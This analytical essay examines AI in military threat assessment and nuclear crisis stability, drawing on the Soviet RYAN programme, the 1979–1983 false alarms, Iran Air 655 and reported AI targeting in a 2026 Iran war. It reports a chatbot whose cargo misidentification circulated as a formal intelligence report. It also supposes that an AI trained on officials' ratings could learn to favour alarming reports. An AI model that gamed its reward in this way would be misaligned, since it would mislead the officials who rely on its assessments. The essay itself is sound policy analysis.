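# International institutions for AI-enabled military threat assessment and crisis stability

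## How states judge threats in a crisis, and where AI enters

Threat assessment means judging whether, how and how soon an opponent will attack. Armed forces do it from sensor data and intelligence, and the United States and Russia do it around the clock, because a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between them. Governments are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into this work. The main worry is its effect on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Software that mistakes an exercise for an attack, or that makes an opponent's missiles easier to find, can unintentionally weaken crisis stability. Software can also strengthen it by exposing a false alarm. Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows through error or misreading, against the wishes of the leaders. International institutions matter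 here because one government's tools affect what another government has reason to fear.

So far, little of this AI use is strictly nuclear. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that the US Department of Defense is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a press report on the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly says that nuclear-armed states probably use AI in nuclear command for support jobs such as maintenance and monitoring. But conventional systems can also lead to nuclear escalation. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, SIPRI (2025) points out that conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. The same American satellites watch for nuclear and non-nuclear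 attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead.

### From sensor to leader

States use both intelligence and early warning to judge whether an attack is coming or under way. Intelligence includes intercepted messages, pictures of airfields and ports, and reports from embassies, which over days or weeks give officials a sense of how likely war is. Early warning works faster, using satellites, radars and analysts to watch for an attack in preparation or under way. An infrared satellite picks up the heat of a rocket motor soon after ignition, and a ground radar sees the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed over the horizon. A warning crew compares the readings, looks for innocent explanations and passes an assessment to senior commanders, who brief the leader. All of this, together with the means of sending an order back down, makes up nuclear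 command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons.

States differ in who can order a nuclear strike and how quickly their forces can launch one. SIPRI notes that the leader alone can give the order in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require a collective decision. Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover an error.

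AI is used, or soon will be, at four stages of judging and responding to a threat: sensing, fusing data, predicting intent and proposing options. Sensing is the narrowest of these tasks, and software can draw on physics to do it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other tools could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd patterns in the readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Detecting faulty sensors would be useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

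In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software must fuse live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture, and display a result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. Its alerts carry confidence scores and can go to an analyst who decides, to a human who only supervises, or straight into an automated workflow.

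A reported episode from spring 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, illustrates how fusing intelligence sources can fail. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) sets out the steps in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence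 and stopped the operation. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's request for comment. If it is right, the familiar format was a large part of the problem, because it made a chatbot's mistake look like ordinary analysis.

Predicting intent is harder than either. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, which more data can solve, from mysteries, such as another government's intentions or resolve. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows known physical laws. But when a government moves its bombers, the same movement could be part of an attack, a bluff or a drill. AI models have become much more capable since SIPRI made this point in mid-2025, but greater capability does not provide the missing evidence of intent. The opponent's leaders may not even have decided what to do. The Pentagon's tender nonetheless calls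 for software that uncovers "predictive threat behaviors".

Some software also proposes what to do. Senior US officers see a key role for AI in the command and control of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as Schuler describes it, covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

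A decision-support system is software that sorts information, flags threats or proposes options to a human who decides. Having a human decide is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgment. Experimenters have measured this tendency, called automation bias, in simulated crises. SIPRI adds that users who fully understand a system's logic may still lack the time to check a particular output, and that layout and phrasing alone can nudge a reader towards an escalatory conclusion even when the software has recommended nothing.

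### The threshold for striking first

A small model makes it easier to see what all this does to crisis stability. Suppose that a government can either strike now or wait. Let p be the chance, as its leaders believe it, that the opponent will attack if they wait. Let F be the cost to them of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows, and S the cost of being struck first. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p and, in this bare version, nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × S. Striking first looks better than waiting when p × S is greater than F, which is to say when

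p > F/S.

With F = 60 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.6, so leaders would have to think an attack more than 60% likely before striking first seemed less harmful than waiting. If better targeting lets them destroy more of the opponent's missiles on the ground, fewer can be fired back. If F falls to 20 as a result, the threshold drops to 0.2. Leaders then need only think an attack more than 20% likely, even though the opponent has done nothing new.

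*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares how badly a country would fare by striking first with how badly it might fare by waiting and risking an enemy first strike. It defines stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. Perception matters because each side also makes this comparison from the other's position. If country A's F falls, country B has reason to raise its own p, and A, knowing this, has reason to raise its p in turn. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how a small initial probability of attack might multiply in this way between two rational players who both understand their predicament.

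AI can change all three quantities. Threat assessment produces p. Targeting lowers F, and AI that helps track mobile missiles would do so directly. Protection changes both costs, because forces that can survive an attack make being struck first less disastrous for their owner and striking first less rewarding for the opponent. Around 1960, Schelling argued for such forces in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* on the ground that they need not react to every false alarm.

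Missile defence can weaken crisis stability, even though it sounds protective. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged stability at the time to be robust, but concluded that a nationwide shield built by either superpower would generally erode it. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that a shield reduces F by a larger share than S, because it copes better with ragged retaliation from a force that has already been hit than with a full first strike. By that reasoning, an AI-run Golden Dome belongs in the same calculation as AI-aided targeting.

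F is also a belief, and people get it wrong. Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, reports in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* on wargames that gave players on the brink of nuclear conflict a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. The rules described the scope and duration of its effects as unclear. Players disregarded this uncertainty and overestimated the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most prone to this. Schneider expects AI to inspire the same overconfidence.

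The model leaves out a good deal, including leaders' options to negotiate or take half-measures. Dispersing bombers, for example, lowers a state's own S but looks to the other side like preparation for war. When a first strike would leave most of the opponent's arsenal intact, F is nearly as large as S, so the threshold is close to 1 and almost no level of suspicion would justify attacking. The largest nuclear powers are roughly in this position with each other. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, with or without AI, and is more concerned about smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

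### What an alarm is worth

How high should p go when the alarm sounds? Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when no attack is under way. That sounds like a machine to trust. But the answer depends on the prior, the chance of attack that a well-informed official would have given just before the alarm. Bayes' rule says how to combine them:

chance of attack given an alarm = (prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.001).

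Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other readings. If 1 reading in 100,000 comes from an attack in calm times, ten million readings would include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack. If a crisis raised the rate to 1 in 100, ten thousand readings would include 100 attacks. The same detector would again catch 99 but give only about 10 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

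| Prior chance of attack | After an alarm, with 0.1% false alarms | After an alarm, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1% | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | about 91% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% | about 99% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a tenfold cut in false alarms. In calm times, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack rises from 1% to 9%, so even a much better detector would be wrong ten times out of eleven when it sounded. The middle row is of interest for crisis stability because a 50% chance of attack falls between the two thresholds for striking. With the old targeting, the threshold is 0.6, and leaders who followed the model would wait. Better targeting lowers it to 0.2, so the same alarm would give them reason to strike.

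The prior comes from the slow stream, intelligence, where AI is already in use. A false report like the one about the Chinese ship would not set off a missile detector, but it could raise officials' prior, moving them down a row in the table and making every later alarm look more convincing.

The 91% figure also assumes that the detector gives false alarms no more often in a crisis than in peacetime, when engineers measured the rate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces disperse, exercises multiply and opponents jam each other's sensors. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack falls to 50%, but an officer relying on the manual still believes it is 91%. Nobody can test for this properly, because there has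 been no nuclear war to supply the data. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), went further, saying that AI systems cannot adapt to novelty and would fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. His claim about novelty is less convincing now, but the data are still lacking, and an alert's confidence score is no more reliable than the data used to calculate it.

The usual remedy is a second opinion. SIPRI recommends training and redundancy that let operators cross-check information from several sources and systems. How much this helps depends on whether the sources' errors are independent. If two detectors as good as the one above have independent errors, then in calm times both give a false alarm together only once in a million readings, and a double alarm means a 91% chance of attack. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both, they give false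 alarms together about once in 10,000 readings. A double alarm then means only about a 9% chance of attack, the same as an alarm from one detector with a tenth of the errors. Adding more detectors with the same weakness would not raise that chance. A satellite and a radar rely on different physics and rarely share a fault. Two AI models may well share one if they were trained on the same data or use the same feed, so an analyst who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may have much less reason for confidence than they think.

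### Less time, or more

Pessimists think AI shortens the time for decisions and hides errors. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that faster processing on one side pushes its rivals to keep up, until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. The models' reasoning remains largely opaque, so an official who doubts an assessment has little means of checking it. Keeping a human in the loop has failed before with much simpler machines. Chatham House notes that in 2003 the American Patriot system shot down several friendly aircraft with operators in place. A moderator in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* described an emerging expectation that AI will influence nuclear decisions "whether decision-makers realize it or not".

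Optimists argue that AI improves information and so gives leaders more time. Agahi argues, with some reservations, that analysts may be unable to get through all the satellite and radar data in a crisis, and that sorting software frees them to focus on credible threats. The arithmetic partly supports this, because a good detector is also useful when it raises no alarm. In the crisis case above, a reading without an alarm lowers the probability that an attack is under way from a prior of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, and a leader who trusts that reading can wait. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses the idea that AI will start a nuclear war anytime soon.

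The disagreement about time is over how the minutes saved by the software would be used. If analysis takes five seconds instead of five minutes, the leader may have nearly five more minutes to think. Or the armed forces may use the faster analysis to respond sooner, and the opponent may do the same. Which of these happens depends on procedures rather than the software, and governments can make agreements about procedures.

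The pessimists currently have the better evidence on hidden errors, at least for general-purpose chatbots that read and write intelligence. If CNN's sources are right, the Chinese ship incident was a real near miss, though it is somewhat reassuring that people caught the mistake. CNN also found, as Schuler relays, that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The benefits for sensing are still mostly promises, and Agahi describes what Northrop Grumman's software could do "if successful". But a program that classifies missile tracks is so different from a chatbot that guesses at a ship's cargo that the record of one is little evidence about the other. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no model or simulation can capture how the nuclear command system as a whole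 would behave in a real crisis, and argues for precaution on that ground. Schneider worries about users who trust everything, which leads to accidents, or trust nothing, which leaves armed forces unable to respond.

### What an international body can do

Rivals have a selfish reason to work together on this. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) argued that military cooperation with potential enemies can improve a country's own military posture. In the model, a government is safer when its opponent's p is low, and the government can help keep p low.

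An international body, whether a United Nations organ or a centre that two countries run between them, can perform seven functions:

- Communicate: keep a channel open through which leaders or officers can ask what an alarm or a movement means. A credible answer lowers p within minutes.
- Notify: pass on advance notice of missile tests, exercises or patrols by uncrewed craft, so that a warning crew has the innocent explanation to hand.
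- Share data: give each side readings from the other's sensors or from a common pool. The gain is large if the errors are independent and small if they are not.
- Monitor: watch a border, a sea area or a class of weapons continuously, with the body's own staff or instruments.
- Investigate: establish after an incident what happened, including what the software contributed, so that states learn how often their systems fail.
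- Set rules: agree on what AI may and may not do, how states must test it, and which decisions stay with humans.
- Verify: check by inspection or monitoring that a state keeps its commitments.

Garcia finds no universally accepted framework for assessing the risks of military AI and very little openness about what states are building, which encourages each state to assume the worst about the others. Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary or agreed steps such as notifications that make intentions easier to read, remain underdeveloped.

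The functions also differ in how much secrecy they require a state to give up. A state using a hotline reveals almost nothing it does not choose to. Verifying a rule about software could require a state to show inspectors the code, training data and operating procedures of the systems it most wants to hide, and the state could change the software the day after they left. A body that runs a hotline well may therefore be unable to verify anything about AI.

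## Machine-aided warning in the Cold War: the Soviet RYAN programme and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Governments were using computers to judge threats long before modern AI. In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn of an American surprise attack. The effort around it became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". Much of the public evidence comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990). The Board, which advises the US president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government declassified the report in 2015, with deletions.

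### A score out of 100

The model fixed the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. According to the Board, it held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and natural resources. The programme's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at a score of 60, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board relays a claim that a pre-emptive Soviet attack would then have followed within weeks, but it found no evidence that the Politburo, the Communist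 Party's ruling committee, ever made plans based on the score.

A score of this kind measures strength but not intent. KGB analysts assumed that an America with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. In terms of the threshold p > F/S, they were estimating how low F had fallen for Washington and treating that estimate as p. Because the score included the economy, a few years of poor Soviet growth could appear as a rising danger of nuclear war, whatever Washington was planning. The Board suspects that the score still influenced the top leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

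### What the agents had to count

In May 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war, and he ordered agents abroad to look for the preparations. The CIA historian Fischer (1997) notes in *A Cold War Conundrum* that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 shaped the effort. Some targets were obvious, such as NATO's war plans and the aircraft from which Reagan would command a nuclear war. Less obvious ones included movements of gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings.

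Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found more warning signs listed in the archives of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Agents were to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, museums evacuating their collections, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

Each of these indicators has some logic. A government that expected nuclear war might well stock up on blood, but blood drives also happen all the time. The final list, which the Warsaw Pact services settled only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any given fortnight, about 15 would appear in an ordinary one. Headquarters would need to know that normal figure before it could draw any conclusion from a count of 15 or 20.

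The reporting rules made this worse. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Regular reports of quiet fortnights would have given analysts a baseline for comparison, but the London station often missed the deadline, and Moscow's praise went to alarming items. Moscow also singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. None of the London political officers who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, but they forwarded what they could find. In March 1984, a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".

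KGB field reports usually left out their sources, so a reader at headquarters could not tell that a strategic warning had come from a newspaper. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship in 2026 gained credibility in much the same way, because it appeared in the format of an intelligence report. The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. American agencies may also have contributed to this cycle. The FBI noted that some double agents had passed on material that Moscow could have read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

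### The dispute over Able Archer 83

The dispute over how dangerous all this became centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the exercise's fictional script, in which a war that began in Yemen spread until the Soviet Union took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

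The Board thought that some Soviet leaders feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. NATO was testing new release procedures and simulated moving up through the stages of alert, and Soviet doctrine had long assumed that an attack would begin from a large manoeuvre. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units, and most flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes an American general's account of photographs taken on 9 November, which showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air defence alert in East Germany. The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that spent 12 years getting the Board's report released, presented it as proof that the scare was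 real. The Board was more careful, admitting that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that US intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

Miles argues that the scare is largely a myth, built on the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real assessment. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business, although it had met in emergency session when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September. By Miles's account, the Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use, when commanders who feared an attack would probably have kept the alert in place.

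Miles has the better evidence on the political leadership, because he uses Eastern documents, whereas the Board had American files and Western interviews. His case is weaker on what individual commanders feared, since the KGB's archives remain largely closed and much of the testimony comes from officials speaking years later.

The two accounts also conflict over RYAN itself. According to the Board, the model was in use by the end of the 1970s and its results went regularly to the Politburo. Miles describes RYAN as a research project, and quotes the head of KGB foreign intelligence telling the Stasi in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Perhaps the name referred to both an older model of the balance of power and a planned system for processing the indicators. Whichever account is right, agents were already collecting the indicators.

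The Board's most useful criticism was of American intelligence analysis. In December 1983 CIA analysts judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Two formal estimates in 1984 flatly denied that Soviet leaders saw a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board objected to the certainty as much as to the conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out a few rival explanations and rate each separately for its likelihood and for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. An explanation with a 20% chance of being right can still be the most dangerous one to ignore. Software that gives officials only the most likely explanation of an opponent's behaviour would repeat the mistake made in the 1984 estimates.

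### Three false alarms

RYAN looked for preparations over weeks and months. The alarms of 1979 to 1983 came from early warning systems, which left officers only minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

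The cause was software that simulated an attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Staff were using it to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow crossed into the live warning display. Satellites and radars detected no launches. Officers at NORAD thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, and the command took eight minutes to reach its conclusion. Nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

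The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call in the night reporting first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute from phoning Carter when another call told him that other warning systems showed no missiles. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The story includes a mistakenly loaded exercise tape, which fits November, but the figure of 2,200 seems more likely to have come from the fault in June.

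That fault was in a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's computer sent routine messages to other headquarters giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines and the president's airborne command post taxied into position. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off even though officers had already established that the alarm was false. It stayed up for several hours. Once again the sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action.

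The same false data reappeared on 6 June. A White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm at a lower level this time, though some crews again started their engines. Engineers blamed the chip but later could not reproduce the failure in tests.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the new Oko satellite system reported five American missiles with the highest level of confidence. The cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, called headquarters and reported a malfunction. In some popular accounts, such as The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once but twice in 1983*, he kept the alarm from his superiors. Miles writes that Petrov dismissed the warning immediately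 and that the General Staff accepted his verdict straight away. The system gave at most 25 minutes' warning, so the decision took only a small part of that time. Nazir and Imtiaz think a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if Petrov had not dismissed the warning, but the General Staff's readiness to believe him makes that doubtful.

### Which safeguards survive when AI fuses the sensors

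In both American alarms the sensors were working properly. The fault was in the computers that displayed or passed on the warning, and officers worked around it by checking what the satellites and radars were reporting. In November 1979 three headquarters saw the same false attack because a single computer system supplied all three screens, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. AI that fuses many feeds into one picture is vulnerable at the same point, between the sensors and the warning crew. The crew keeps the safeguard only if it can still see each sensor's own reading over a connection that does not run through the fusion software.

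The 1983 alarm is a stronger case for AI because the sensor was at fault, and software trained on many images of sunlit cloud might have prevented the alarm. Data fusion could therefore reduce sensor errors while adding errors of another kind.

Decision time is harder to preserve. Soviet planners calculated that the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning, as long as NORAD needed to identify a false alarm in 1979, although the Board points out that the missile could not reach Moscow from there. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that in October 1979, after a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, Brzezinski's military assistant wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Faster software could recover some of this time.

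Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" rule, under which unusual inputs would slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. The rule is sensible for a state whose forces can survive an attack, but a state that fears losing its missiles on the ground would worry that an opponent could deliberately create unusual inputs just before striking.

Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could overrule his console because he understood the satellites and knew they could fail, whereas an official who sees a 94% probability from a deep learning model cannot reconstruct how the model reached it. This seems right about senior officials, who would meet such a system for the first time in a crisis, but it is less convincing about warning crews. Petrov only needed to know that a system in its first year or so made mistakes, not how the computer had made its calculations, and a crew can learn that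 a neural network makes mistakes by working with it. But a very good system would give them little practice. In 1979 the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Rarer false alerts might end that complacency, but crews would then have less experience of correctly doubting an alarm.

Context also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the Archive cites, argues that the American alarms could have gone much worse had they coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Context sets the prior probability of an attack, which affects how likely an alarm is to be real. AI could distort this assessment by combining political intelligence and sensor readings into a single score. An official who then factored in their own worry about the crisis would be counting the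 tension twice. Showing the political intelligence and sensor readings separately would avoid this.

### How far RYAN resembles a learned model

RYAN only partly resembles today's AI, because people chose its indicators and argued over them. In 1983 the head of the Stasi complained that the proposed catalogue was too narrow, and an expert who thought blood drives meant nothing could in principle have asked for a lower weight. A learned model gets its weights from examples, and it may have no single weight for blood drives that an expert could dispute. But if it were trained on records of thousands of peacetime blood drives, it would probably learn that they are weak evidence of coming war, and so should judge them better than the KGB did.

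It would still lack examples of the run-up to a nuclear attack, so its designers would have to use simulations, conventional wars or their own theories of how an attack begins. RYAN's designers had the same problem and relied on the example of the Second World War.

RYAN most closely resembles AI-enabled threat assessment in the reporting and incentives around its computer model. A better algorithm would still have received newspaper stories presented as secret intelligence and material passed on by American double agents. An AI system trained on senior officials' ratings of how useful reports are may also learn to favour alarming ones if the officials reward alarm. The London station learned the same lesson from the praise for its blood-donor report. Miles found plenty of scepticism about RYAN among the professionals, including a senior party official who noted that American computers had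 mistaken geese for missiles. An AI tool with a good record in other work might meet less doubt.

### The absence of international bodies

None of these accounts mentions a United Nations organ, or any other body that included both sides, helping to resolve the alarms. NORAD is binational, but both its members were on the same side. National officers resolved each alarm with national equipment, and in 1983 the Soviet Union did so in secret.

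The United States and the Soviet Union had a channel for urgent messages about nuclear incidents, which they updated in a secret protocol of September 1976, in force from the following March. The National Security Archive revealed the protocol in 2022, and its accounts contain no evidence that either side used the channel during an alarm. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington briefed its NATO allies before it answered him. On 4 December a mid-level American official delivered a reply that called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about the tone.

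An international body probably could not have settled any of these alarms in eight minutes. Advance notification of launches would not have helped, because nobody had launched anything. The 1995 alarm in Russia was different because it followed a real launch, of a Norwegian research rocket. If asked during one of the earlier alarms, the other government would have truthfully denied attacking, but an attacking government would have denied it too. Readings from the other side's sensors might have been more convincing, and Washington and Moscow later agreed to set up a joint warning centre.

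The clearer gap was in what followed a false alarm. Each side had reason to fear the other's mistakes, because an alert set off by a faulty computer looks to the other side like preparation for war. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert could start a chain reaction with Soviet warning officers. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Through a joint inquiry, under the 1976 arrangements or a new agreement, Moscow could have learned what had failed and what NORAD was changing. An inquiry into an AI-based warning system would also have to cover how the software was tested and whether crews could still see the separate sensor readings. Both governments would be reluctant to reveal these details.

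## Misidentified targets and who investigates them: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Minab in 2026

Nobody fired during the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Vincennes had Aegis, a computerised combat system, and the American forces in 2026 had Maven, an AI-enabled targeting platform. In both cases, American computers apparently held information that should have cast doubt on the target.

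### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis links a powerful radar to computers that follow many ships and aircraft at once. It gives each one a track number and plots it on large screens in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship in battle. It also records its data on tape, so the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare that data with what the crew told their captain, Will Rogers.

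The airliner, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was near its route, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes after take-off, Rogers's crew launched two missiles at what they believed was an F-14 fighter coming in to attack.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
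| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had left the identification equipment trained on the airfield after the Airbus moved on, and Fogarty thought it had picked up a military plane on the ground. The supposed descent is harder to explain. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it off a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Dotterway (1992), in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, suggested a further cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong altitude.

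Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. This is a fair assessment of the radar, but it understates the shortcomings of the displays. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but still recommended a better display of altitude.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. In Bayesian terms, the crew started with a high prior, so weak evidence was enough to convince them that the aircraft was attacking. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was not fighting gunboats and judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

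The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, investigated separately and paid more attention to the airliner's side. It counted 11 radio challenges from American ships. Seven went out on a military frequency that the Airbus could not receive. The other four used the civil emergency frequency, but the pilots may not have realised that most of these were meant for them. Meanwhile, the pilots were talking normally to air traffic controllers on frequencies that the warships had no equipment to monitor, a gap that no improvement to Aegis would have closed. ICAO recommended that warships in such areas carry such equipment.

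### Maven and the school

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, now combines satellite images, video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. Its algorithms mark possible targets and can suggest which aircraft or missile should attack them, and officers approve or reject the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike.

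*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. But the pace alone does not rule out careful checks. If each check takes 20 minutes, 1,000 checks take about 333 hours of work. A military that can afford the missiles can also afford the 42 reviewers needed to do that work in a day of eight-hour shifts.

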